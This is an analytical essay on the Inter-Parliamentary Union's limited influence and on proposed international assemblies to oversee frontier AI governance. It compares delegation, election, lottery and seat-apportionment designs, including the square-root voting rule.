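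The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) influenced governments for a time. In 1895 it adopted a draft treaty for an international court of arbitration, written by the Belgian Baron Descamps, who sent it to governments. At the 1899 Hague conference, Descamps served as rapporteur for the committee on arbitration, and the conference set up the first international court. Tsar Nicholas II had called the conference, partly influenced by a Russian diplomat who had attended an IPU meeting.

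After 1945 the IPU lost most of this influence. It played no part in post-war reconstruction, and the UN gave it the same consultative status as a non-governmental organisation. Kissling writes that its resolutions no longer had any effect on actual politics. One reason was that its membership had become larger and more divided, and found it hard to agree on anything that governments had not already negotiated. Another was a shortage of the law professors who had drafted the early treaties. The IPU has recovered some ground since the 1970s, mainly through its work on human rights, women in politics and help for new parliaments.

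The IPU's early success is awkward for anyone who wants an assembly to be both influential and independent, because many of its first members also represented their governments at international conferences. Its high-level contacts dwindled as fewer people did both jobs. Descamps was useful because he was present when governments negotiated.

The IPU's formal meetings have since come to resemble the diplomacy that Gobat wanted to curb. Bien, Maddah and Malang attended the 2023 Assembly in Bahrain as invited observers. They report in *National legislators in global governance* that all delegations acted as representatives of their states, and that differences between government and opposition were "undetectable". This was one Assembly, and opponents from the same country may argue in private. Still, such public unity would serve a government well if it wanted parliamentary endorsement of its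 foreign policy.

To give a government cover, an assembly must also have an audience. Rocabert and colleagues leave open whether weak parliamentary bodies convince anybody, and warn that such bodies could lend "unwarranted legitimacy" to undemocratic organisations. According to Kissling, the media take little interest in IPU meetings, except in the developing countries that host some of them. Most voters have probably never heard of the IPU, so a government gains little at home from its approval. This obscurity also makes it easy for delegates to avoid explaining themselves.

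### What happens when delegates go home?

The IPU responds to the charge that its texts have no effect by saying that parliaments are supposed to carry them out. Article 7 of its statutes requires parliaments to submit the resolutions at home, inform the government and report back, but sets no penalty for those that do none of this. A delegation can lose votes for being all male, but not for failing to inform its own parliament.

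Article 6 also requires an annual report, but since 2017 the IPU has asked each parliament for one only every four years. In 2019, 31 of the 45 parliaments whose turn it was replied (IPU, 2020). In 2024, 30 of 37 replied, or 81%. The rate then fell to 76%, with 29 of 38 replying (IPU, 2025).

The fullest picture of compliance comes from IPU's *Annual Members' reporting exercise* (2024), which also includes eight parliaments that volunteered.

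| What parliaments said they had done | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Told their parliament about the results of the two 2023 Assemblies | 76% |
| Held a debate on their participation in the IPU | 41% |
| Passed laws, adopted decisions or took other action in response | 38% |

These are parliaments' own accounts of what they did, and the seven that did not answer the questionnaire probably did less. Even among those that answered, about a quarter did not confirm the most basic step, telling colleagues what the Assembly decided.

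The last figure is also the least reliable. One of the IPU's examples is Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which it links to the values of a declaration adopted in Luanda in October 2023. But Australia's parliament passed the law creating the commission in 2022, and the commission opened in July 2023. Liechtenstein's cybersecurity law came only two months after an IPU resolution on cybercrime, which is very little time to draft and pass a law in response. Benin is a better example, because its parliament adopted a law on chemicals and waste after an IPU workshop on the subject.

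Some parliaments take the duty to report seriously. The German delegation's written reports go online and to the relevant committees, and the Bundestag shares the results with the foreign ministry. In Rwanda the whole parliament debated the delegation's report on the Bahrain Assembly. Qatar's delegation briefed the Shura Council, which published the outcomes on its website and social media. But reporting alone does not make delegates accountable, since Qataris who read about what their delegates did and disliked it could not vote against them.

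Elsewhere, what happens to a resolution depends on whether a delegate makes the effort to follow it up. Bien and colleagues concluded that many parliaments have no procedure for dealing with what the IPU adopts, and that delegations seem to pass little on to committees at home. The observers still met delegates who cared a great deal about the work and who valued private meetings between two delegations more than the resolutions.

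Those conversations may have effects that a survey about resolutions would miss. In *Do international parliaments matter*, Koenig-Archibugi and Bareis (2022) studied many organisations and countries over several decades and found that the more often parliamentarians met in international bodies, the more alike their governments' foreign policy positions became. This is the best evidence against the claim that such meetings change nothing. It is less useful for judging representation, since governments' positions can converge without moving closer to what their voters want.

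### Lending standing to authoritarian parliaments

The IPU's readmission of Niger shows what an unelected body can gain from membership. According to the Zambian speaker's *Statement on the Decisions of the 151st Inter-Parliamentary Union Assembly* (Mutti, 2025), the speaker of Niger's advisory council put his case in person to the Executive Committee and the Governing Council, and members debated it at length before agreeing to give the council a seat. The same Assembly approved a statement condemning a military takeover in Madagascar, although Niger's rulers had taken power the same way two years earlier.

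There is less evidence for the IPU's argument that it can influence such parliaments from within than for the effect on foreign policy. Koenig-Archibugi and Bareis found no robust link between taking part in international parliamentary bodies and better protection of civil rights. An average across countries could hide benefits for particular people, such as the jailed parliamentarians whose cases the IPU's human rights committee takes up. In the 2024 survey, 41% of parliaments said they had acted on that committee's decisions, up from 18% in 2020. This is a good argument for the committee, but accepting it doesn't require treating Niger's council as a parliament.

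### Outside the room in Geneva

In the Pact for the Future, adopted in 2024, governments promised to deepen the UN's engagement with national parliaments. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, was a chance to see whether governments wanted parliaments at their talks on AI. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states. They list companies, civil society, academics and technical experts among the other participants, but not parliaments.

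Before the meeting, IPU's *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026), a briefing note for parliaments, explained how members could attend. The high-level governmental segment was for ministers and senior officials, so the note advised parliamentarians to ask their governments to include them in the national delegation. The IPU also planned a side event on how parliaments can oversee AI. Its later news report was headlined "IPU brings parliaments into the heart of global AI talks". That headline is stronger than the report supports, since the side event is the only part of the Dialogue it describes. The IPU reported shared messages and useful contacts, but did not claim any change in the Dialogue's results.

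If governments had wanted parliamentary endorsement of their AI talks, they could easily have had it, but they didn't try to get it. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the cover theory well. It fits the research on international organisations better. Rocabert and colleagues expect governments to turn to experts and interested groups when a body has a specific task, and the Dialogue had both, including a scientific panel of 40 members. Those groups can also give governments cover. When the Pacific Islands Forum offered civil society a role in its decisions, people involved complained that the leaders still controlled the outcome.

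Companies had easier access to heads of government that summer. In June, G7 leaders had lunch with executives from AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The UN's telecommunications agency has launched a commission of about 44 members, whom Tanner and colleagues describe as heads of state and government, heads of UN agencies and industry executives.

Governments can get cover from parliamentarians without an international assembly, by including them in their own delegations. A parliamentarian who joins one can watch the main talks, but as the guest of the ministers she is supposed to scrutinise. In the IPU's 2024 survey, 60% of parliaments said they had pressed for members to go to UN meetings this way. Romania's parliament does it regularly. Morocco put 15 lawmakers on its delegation to two UN human rights bodies, where they described their work for treaties and reforms.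 They may have been sincere, but they were helping to present their state's record to the people examining it.

The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Parliaments that want to influence it have until then to find out what their governments plan to say.

### Sixty-eight active countries

A second test is whether the meetings have affected national law. The IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a list it updates regularly, recorded activity in 68 countries by May 2026. The list is a useful guide to what parliaments are doing, but it does not measure the IPU's influence, and the IPU does not claim that it does.

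The IPU's list includes almost any activity, from laws and inquiries to working groups and seminars. The entry for China consists largely of a government report, discussion at the yearly political meetings and a set of rules. The IPU notes that government agencies issued those rules without a formal act of the legislature. In Burkina Faso, the transitional assembly asked a minister to explain the country's progress on AI.

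Much of the activity also began before the IPU's October 2024 resolution, so the resolution can't have caused it. Canada's government introduced its AI bill in June 2022. Australia's Senate set up a committee on AI in March 2024, and Bahrain's upper house approved an AI law that April. Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill two months after the resolution, but the bill dated from 2023 and the IPU says the EU's AI Act inspired it. According to the list, the Act also influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. None of the 14 entries from Algeria to Cyprus names an IPU meeting as an influence.

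In January 2026 the Cypriot parliament hosted a conference on AI for parliamentarians as part of the country's EU presidency, and in March it passed a law against deepfakes. The conference may have hastened the law, but it is at least as likely that members who already cared about deepfakes were responsible for both.

Parliaments had many other reasons to act on AI after 2022, starting with ChatGPT. The US Congress, which does not belong to the IPU, has considered many AI bills. To find out whether the meetings had an effect, a researcher would have to compare parliaments that sent members to a meeting with similar ones that did not, and check whether their bills contained anything specific from it. Searching later bills for the wording of the 2024 resolution would be an easy first step. A shared phrase would be weak evidence of influence if it also appeared in the EU's AI Act, and much stronger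 evidence if the IPU's delegates had written it themselves.

### Better questions for ministers

The most promising defence of these assemblies is that they help parliamentarians scrutinise their own governments, which has little to do with the resolutions the assemblies pass. At home, parliamentarians can summon ministers, amend laws and withhold money. But a minister just back from an AI summit usually knows much more about it than the members asking the questions. A delegate who has spoken to colleagues from ten other countries can narrow that gap.

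Suppose Ilse Varga, the imaginary delegate from a governing party, learns over coffee that a neighbouring government has told its parliament it will support independent tests of frontier models at the next Global Dialogue. Back home, she asks her minister in committee whether their country will do the same. The minister has to say yes or no, or visibly avoid the question, and voters learn something in each case. Varga needs no resolution to do this, and it would work just as well if the Assembly's text on AI were worthless.

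On other subjects, parliamentarians do take what they learn at international assemblies back to their own parliaments. The IPU reports that members of the French delegation raise the cases of persecuted parliamentarians in committee hearings, foreign policy debates and written questions to the government. Norway's delegation sends these cases to the foreign affairs committee, whose members use them to prepare for meetings about the countries concerned. A parliamentarian who attended the Geneva sessions on AI could likewise have used the examples from Jordan and Romania to ask questions at home.

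It is not known whether this happens often. Kissling (2011), in *The Legal and Political Status of International Parliamentary Institutions*, concluded that international parliamentary bodies increasingly carry out genuine oversight, but much of it concerns the organisations they belong to. Bien and colleagues note that research has yet to test how these bodies affect members' control of their own governments, and suggest looking at opposition members in particular. That is sensible, because a member of the governing party who learns something embarrassing to the government may prefer to raise it with the minister privately.

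AI would be a good subject for the test. A researcher could count the questions about AI that members who went to Kuala Lumpur asked ministers in the year before and the year after, and do the same for party colleagues who stayed at home. Those who went were probably more interested in AI to begin with, so the change in each group's count matters more than the total.

What delegates learn is also more useful if they share it. The Parliament of Kenya's report on the Kuala Lumpur meeting names the two members and two officials who went, and records what Senator Enoch Wambua said there. Any member can use it to question a minister, including those who did not attend.

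## How could a parliamentary body on frontier AI be composed?

Delegates can question their own ministers without any new institution. But if governments ever set up an international authority for frontier AI, no national parliament could summon the people who ran it. Several groups have proposed an assembly that could, though they disagree about who should sit in it. National parliaments might send members from all their parties, voters might elect members directly, the founders might admit only democracies, or organisers might pick ordinary citizens by lottery.

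### Members from every party

The most detailed plan is for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA), an advisory body alongside the General Assembly, where governments sit. A campaign for it began in 2007, and by December 2025 more than 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries supported it. In *The proposal of a UN Parliamentary Assembly*, the UNPA Campaign proposes that each state could at first choose whether its voters or its parliament select its members, with the long-term aim that voters elect all of them.

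When a parliament sends its own members, they should reflect its political spectrum as closely as possible, according to UNPA Campaign's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is stricter than PACE's "fair representation". If a governing party held 52% of a parliament and two opposition parties held 33% and 15%, a delegation of 14 would include seven, five and two of their members. If the country had only one seat, the governing party would probably take it. UNPA Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009) describes four models of a UN parliamentary assembly in which Andreas Bummel, a co-founder of the campaign, gave every country at least two seats so that both the majority and the minority could attend. The UN had 192 members then, so these minimum seats came to 384, about half of an assembly of 675 to 809.

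The campaign suggests weakening governments' hold on delegates through secret ballots, seating by political group, and rules against tracking how delegates vote or recalling them before their term ends. A secret ballot would free Ilse Varga, the imaginary delegate, from her chief whip's threats, but it would also hide her vote from her voters. A fixed term without recall looks like a better compromise, because her vote could stay public. She would still depend on the whip for a second term, unless the rules allowed only one.

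Countries without free elections could also take part, as long as their delegates came from the national parliament, "inclusive of opposition factions", and the government did not appoint them. That condition would achieve little in parliaments without an opposition, where it matters most. Cambodia's National Assembly had no opposition members after the 2018 election, and China's National People's Congress (NPC) has no opposition faction. The campaign hopes that working with democratic colleagues would have a democratising effect on such delegates, but research on existing bodies offers little support for this.

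Democracy Without Borders, which leads the campaign, has applied the plan to AI. It argues that humans may not be able to keep control of a superintelligence's goals, and that the necessary safeguards would require strong global governance. It wants a UN framework convention on AI, an expert panel, and a global authority with inspectors and a remit that includes military AI. It argues that such a powerful regime would need democratic supervision. Since no UNPA exists, a dedicated "AI Assembly" would supervise the regime for now, and the convention could include a clause transferring that role to a UNPA later.

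The proposal is dated, since it called for a world conference on AI in 2023. The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, but no authority with inspectors, so an AI Assembly would now have very little to supervise. Supporters could reasonably wait for a convention, but they would have to get the assembly into its first draft, because governments seldom give single-task organisations a parliamentary body or strengthen one later.

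The campaign for a UNPA says that the IPU exists to strengthen oversight by national parliaments and has no interest in becoming a UNPA itself. Anders Johnsson, then the IPU's secretary general, wrote in 2005 that a separate assembly made little practical or political sense.

### What direct election changed in Europe

In November 1945 Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary, suggested to the House of Commons a study of a directly elected world assembly. Nobody has held such an election. The closest precedent is the European Parliament, which began in 1952 as the assembly of the European Coal and Steel Community, with 78 members sent by the parliaments of six countries.

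Majorities in the national parliaments largely decided who went to the European Parliament. Italy's sent no Communists until 1969, although the party was winning about a quarter of the national vote, and France's sent none until 1973. The 1957 Treaty of Rome called for direct elections, but the governments did not agree on them until 1976. In June 1979, voters in nine countries elected 410 members to replace the 198 whom their parliaments had appointed.

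The new members quickly used powers that the old ones had not. In December 1979 they rejected the European Community's budget for the first time, a power the Parliament had held since 1977. The following year the European Court of Justice annulled a law on sweeteners because the governments had adopted it without waiting for the Parliament's opinion. Women's share of the seats rose from about 5% to about 16%. The Parliament gained the power to amend and block most laws through treaties that took effect from 1987. Governments had to agree to those treaties, so the elections alone did not produce this power, but they made it harder to argue that the Parliament represented nobody.

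Direct election to the European Parliament did less for accountability than its supporters had hoped. Turnout fell from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014, then rose to about 51% in 2019 and 2024. In 1980 the political scientists Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt called these elections "second-order" national elections, in which voters mainly judge their own government. National parties also choose most of the candidates, so a party leader who dislikes how a member votes can place her too low on the next list to win a seat.

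Another drawback is that members of the European Parliament can no longer also sit in their national parliaments. EU law has banned this since 2004, apart from some temporary exceptions. They therefore can't question their own ministers in the national chamber, which is one of the more useful things an IPU delegate can do.

A world election would be far harder to organise, and governments without free elections at home would be unlikely to allow one for a UN body. *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness* goes further than the UNPA campaign by proposing a gradual move to electing the members of the General Assembly itself, with weighted votes. This would require amendments to the UN Charter, and all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify them. A companion chapter, *World Parliamentary Assembly*, proposes an advisory second chamber in the meantime.

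### A hundred people by lottery

One Project, a non-profit co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, would leave politicians out of the main decisions. Its *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) with two parts. Citizens chosen by lottery would hear from experts, deliberate with the help of facilitators, and decide what AI should be for and which risks are unacceptable. A technical body, answerable to these citizens, would turn their decisions into enforceable standards. Other citizens' assemblies would deal with local matters, such as whether a town should have a data centre.

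Organisers have already tried a world lottery, for the 2021 Global Assembly on climate. They used NASA data on population density to help select 100 people, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). The assembly considered how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively, and anyone could organise a community assembly on the same question.

A random group of 100 people from the world's population would include, on average, 17 or 18 from India, about as many from China and four from the United States. Denmark would have a 7% chance of getting a seat. The lottery would not guarantee any country or party a seat, but it would select people who dislike their government roughly in proportion to their share of the population. It would also reflect majority opinion fairly well. If 60% of the world's people favoured a limit on frontier AI, the chance of a majority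 against it would be about 2% in a random group of 100, compared with nearly a third in a random delegation of five from a country with the same level of support.

A real lottery falls short of this, because many people decline to take part and organisers need local partners to find the rest. The larger weakness is accountability. One Project points out that such assemblies "have no donors to please", but their members also never face voters, serve only once, and can't be removed for a bad decision. Whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing also has considerable influence over members who start with little knowledge of the subject.

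Ireland dealt with this problem by putting its citizens' assembly's proposal on abortion to a referendum in 2018, and two thirds of voters supported it. No such vote is available for the whole world. The recommendations of France's citizens' climate convention were not binding, although One Project describes them that way, and the French government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly chosen by lot therefore needs someone with the authority to adopt its conclusions, usually a politician.

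Supporters launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*. A report listed by The Living Library set out five ways to involve citizens in AI governance, including an independent global assembly, linked dialogues in many countries, and a panel to review AI summits and scientific reports. The review panel could use existing meetings, such as the UN's Global Dialogue. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, had doubts about doing this globally and argued for starting with cities and regions. That would make it easier to act on what people decide, though a city can do little about frontier AI development.

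### Is it worth starting without China?

The founders could also write their own treaty and admit only democracies. UNPA Campaign's *The implementation of a UN Parliamentary Assembly* describes a similar route, in which like-minded governments negotiate a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it, though the campaign wants even this version to be open to every UN member.

A vote in an assembly open only to parliaments chosen in contested elections would be much better evidence of what people want than a vote in the IPU. But someone would have to decide which parliaments qualify. When President Biden invited about 110 governments to a Summit for Democracy in 2021, he included Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo but left out Hungary, an EU member. Democracies can also decay after they join, a problem PACE has found very hard to deal with.

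The need to exclude autocracies also depends on how many seats they would otherwise hold. In Bummel's models, electoral democracies held between 56.9% and 67.1% of the seats. Those figures used ratings from Freedom House, an American research organisation that has reported a worldwide decline in freedom every year since. The democracies' majority is probably smaller now, and it would help only if their delegates agreed with one another.

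One Project accepts that autocracies such as China might not join GAIA. It argues that GAIA could still work as long as the democracies that control the supply of advanced chips cooperated, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on which GAIA is modelled, did not need Soviet agreement on every point. The comparison supports this argument less than One Project suggests, because the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA in 1957. China also makes its own AI chips, so controls on foreign chips might slow its companies without bringing them under the assembly's rules.

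The table compares the designs. The entries on joining and timing are estimates.

| Design | Who authorises members | Who can remove them | Is the opposition present? | Would the United States and China join? | How soon could it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliaments send members by party strength | Voters, at one remove | Party leaders, at reappointment; voters, only by taking away the national seat | Yes, if the parliament has one and gets at least two seats | China possibly; the United States doubtful | A few years after governments agree |
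| Direct election | Voters | Voters, at the next election; party selectors | Yes, where elections are free | Both very unlikely | Decades |
| Democracies only | Voters, directly or at one remove | As in the two designs above | Yes | China no; the United States possibly | About five years for a treaty |
| Lottery | Chance, under the organisers' rules | Nobody | As individuals, without parties | Citizens could attend without their governments joining | Months |

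Neither the United States nor China could veto the creation of a UNPA, because the General Assembly can set up subsidiary bodies under Article 22 of the UN Charter without the Security Council's approval. Funding one would be harder, because the campaign expects the money to come largely from the UN's regular budget. Budget questions need a two-thirds majority, and the United States and China together are due to pay more than 40% of that budget.

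The American government has been hostile to anything like GAIA. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. A purely advisory assembly might be less objectionable, and Congress does send delegations to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. Limiting membership to democracies would also meet Bromund's objection to the IPU, which was that Congress would have to sit alongside the legislatures of undemocratic states, but it would not satisfy members of Congress who object to the cost.

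China's government has been friendlier towards international bodies for AI and proposed a new one in July 2025, but it wants states to run them. The NPC already belongs to the IPU and might well send members to a UNPA if it could choose them itself. Secret ballots and a ban on recall would make those members more independent, but would also make the NPC less likely to send them.

If participants were chosen by lottery, organisers could invite them directly without asking governments to join, at least in the United States. In China, organisers would probably need the authorities' tolerance, and a participant might hesitate to criticise official policy in front of foreigners.

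The treaty for the International Criminal Court was adopted in 1998, after years of negotiation, and entered into force in 2002. Europe took 27 years to move from an appointed assembly to an elected one, even though only a handful of neighbouring democracies were involved. AI is advancing so quickly that only the lottery or a change to the rules of an existing assembly could come soon enough to influence decisions about the next few generations of models.

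### How many seats for each country?

A lottery allocates places by population automatically, but every other design needs a formula. Most proposals for a world assembly use some form of degressive proportionality, in which larger countries get more seats in total but fewer per inhabitant. One well-known version is the square-root rule, which the International Network for a UN Second Assembly proposed for a UN parliamentary assembly in 1987, according to *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016). If S is the total number of seats and p a country's population, then

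seats = S × √p ÷ (the sum of √p over all countries).

An assembly of 100 seats might have four member countries with 1,440, 340, 84 and 1 million people, roughly the populations of India, the United States, Germany and Fiji. The square roots of these figures are 37.9, 18.4, 9.2 and 1, which add up to 66.6. Seats are proportional to the square roots, so the largest country gets 100 × 37.9 ÷ 66.6, or 57 seats. The others get 27.7, 13.8 and 1.5, which are rounded in the table to keep the total at 100.

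| Population (millions) | Equal seats | Proportional seats | Square root | Half proportional, half square root | Five each, the rest by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 | 25 | 77 | 57 | 67 | 65 |
| 340 | 25 | 18 | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| 84 | 25 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

With equal seats, the smallest country has one member for every 40,000 people and the largest has one for every 58 million. With seats proportional to population, the smallest country has none. Seats proportional to the square root of population fall in between, with one member per 25 million people in the largest country and one per million in the smallest. On the IPU's present scale of votes, the four countries would have about 30, 30, 25 and 15 of the 100 seats, which is much closer to equal seats.

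The square root is a convenient midpoint, but it is also meant to give every citizen the same chance of affecting the outcome, wherever they live. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, derived it in 1946 while thinking about votes in the new United Nations.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, set out the argument. Suppose a country has N voters who each vote independently and are equally likely to say yes or no. One voter decides the national result only if all the others split exactly in half. Writing N as 2j + 1, the probability of such a split is (2j)! ÷ (j! × j! × 2²ʲ), which for a large country is close to √(2 ÷ πN). With a million voters, that is about 1 in 1,250. With 100 million, it is about 1 in 12,500, so each voter in the larger country has a tenth of the influence at home. To make up for this, the larger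 country's delegation needs ten times as much voting power as the smaller country's, because it has 100 times as many voters and the square root of 100 is ten.

The argument assumes that each delegation votes as a bloc. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a question on which 30 million Italians say yes and 29 million say no, while all 43 million Spaniards say no and most people in Malta say yes. If Italy's representative votes yes with a weight of 59 million, the 29 million Italians who disagreed are counted as yes votes. Italy and Malta then outvote Spain, although 72 million people are against the proposal and little more than 30 million are for it. Square-root weighting reduces this distortion because it gives less weight to large blocs, in which the largest minorities are overridden.

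If Italy instead sent many members who voted individually, about half would vote no, assuming they reflected opinion at home. The minority's votes would still count, so there would be no reason to shrink the delegation. Each member should then represent the same number of people, so seats should be proportional to population.

A bloc's power can also differ from its share of the seats. In the four-country example, a bloc with 57 of the 100 seats would win every vote by simple majority, and the other 43 seats would have no power. This problem nearly disappears when there are many countries. Życzkowski and Słomczyński calculated that each bloc's power roughly matches its share of the votes if a decision requires about ½ + 1 ÷ √(πM) of the votes, where M is the number of countries. For the UN's 193 members, the threshold would be about 54%.

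Penrose's other assumption, that voters decide independently, is harder to defend. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) confirms that when voters are independent, square-root weights minimise the expected gap between the delegates' vote and a vote of the whole public. But *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) reports that proportional weights quickly do better once people in the same country tend to agree. People in the same country evidently do agree about AI to some extent, since Pew found Americans far more worried about it than South Koreans. Życzkowski and Słomczyński reply that nobody can predict how opinions will be correlated on future questions, so the rules should not depend on a guess.

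Members of a real assembly sometimes vote by country and sometimes by party, as PACE's votes on Russia showed. In *The Composition of the European Parliament* (Grimmett, Pukelsheim and colleagues, 2017), Victoriano Ramírez González therefore proposed distributing half of the Parliament's seats in proportion to population and half in proportion to the square root of population. The same collection includes the "Cambridge Compromise", which would give each country five seats, plus one for every 846,000 people or part of that number, up to a total of 96 per country. Austria, with 8.7 million people, would get 5 + 11 = 16. The last column of the table above applies the same method without the cap. This method is the only one of the three compromises that gives the smallest country enough seats to include an opposition member.

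The UNPA campaign says that delegates would vote individually, which points towards allocating seats in proportion to population, but it rejects that allocation. China would have about 20% of the seats and India 17%, while the 128 least populous states would have only 8% between them. In the models the campaign prefers, China would have between 3% and 10%. Fairness to small countries is a reasonable argument for these models. There is also a practical one, because the General Assembly would have to vote to create the body, and those 128 states make up almost exactly two thirds of the UN's members.

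Two of Bummel's models also factored in each country's share of the UN budget. A similar formula for an AI assembly could give more seats to countries that host the most computing power, which might encourage the United States and China to join. Grimmett and Pukelsheim rejected economic weights for the European Parliament because its members "represent human beings, not economic performance". The objection applies even more strongly to an assembly meant to represent people who bear the risks of AI without owning any of it.

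### Could any such assembly be democratic?

The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), doubted that any choice of members or seats could make an international organisation democratic. He concluded that such an organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He argued that even in democratic countries, citizens find it notoriously difficult to control important decisions on foreign affairs. In his view, they have no reason to expect as much control over a larger, more distant international body as they have over their own government.

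In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, Moravcsik (2004) replied that Dahl's standard is too high, because no existing country meets it either. Voters everywhere ignore most issues most of the time, and democracies leave many technical decisions, such as the approval of medicines, to specialists. Moravcsik proposed comparing international bodies with real democracies instead, and found that the European Union did well on that test because of limits on its powers, control by elected national governments, and its Parliament.

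The reply is more convincing for the EU than for a world assembly on AI, and Moravcsik warned against generalising too quickly. Control through national governments means little to people who cannot vote their government out. Expertise is also a weaker reason to limit public involvement when the question is how much risk of catastrophe a society should accept, because the answer depends on values as well as engineering.

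*Is global democracy possible?* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2011) tested a broader sceptical claim, that democracy has necessary conditions which the world as a whole does not meet, against the history of countries that became democratic. India counts against this claim because it held its first general election in 1951–52, when most of its people were poor, most could not read, and they had no common language. But India had a state that could organise the election and enforce the result, which the world as a whole lacks.

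*A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, an economist's reply printed beside Dahl's chapter, found his pessimism convincing but looked for legitimacy in countries' freedom to join and leave international organisations. That freedom offers little reassurance on frontier AI, because a country that leaves the assembly remains exposed to systems that companies build in other countries.

The force of Dahl's objection depends on the assembly's powers. His doubts apply fully to GAIA, which would set binding worldwide limits on companies and governments, because citizens who disliked those limits could not vote out the people who had set them. A UNPA that could only question officials, demand information and publish advice would take no decisions away from national voters. If its members brought home facts about frontier AI that ministers would have preferred to withhold, voters might gain some of the control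 over foreign policy that Dahl thought they lacked.
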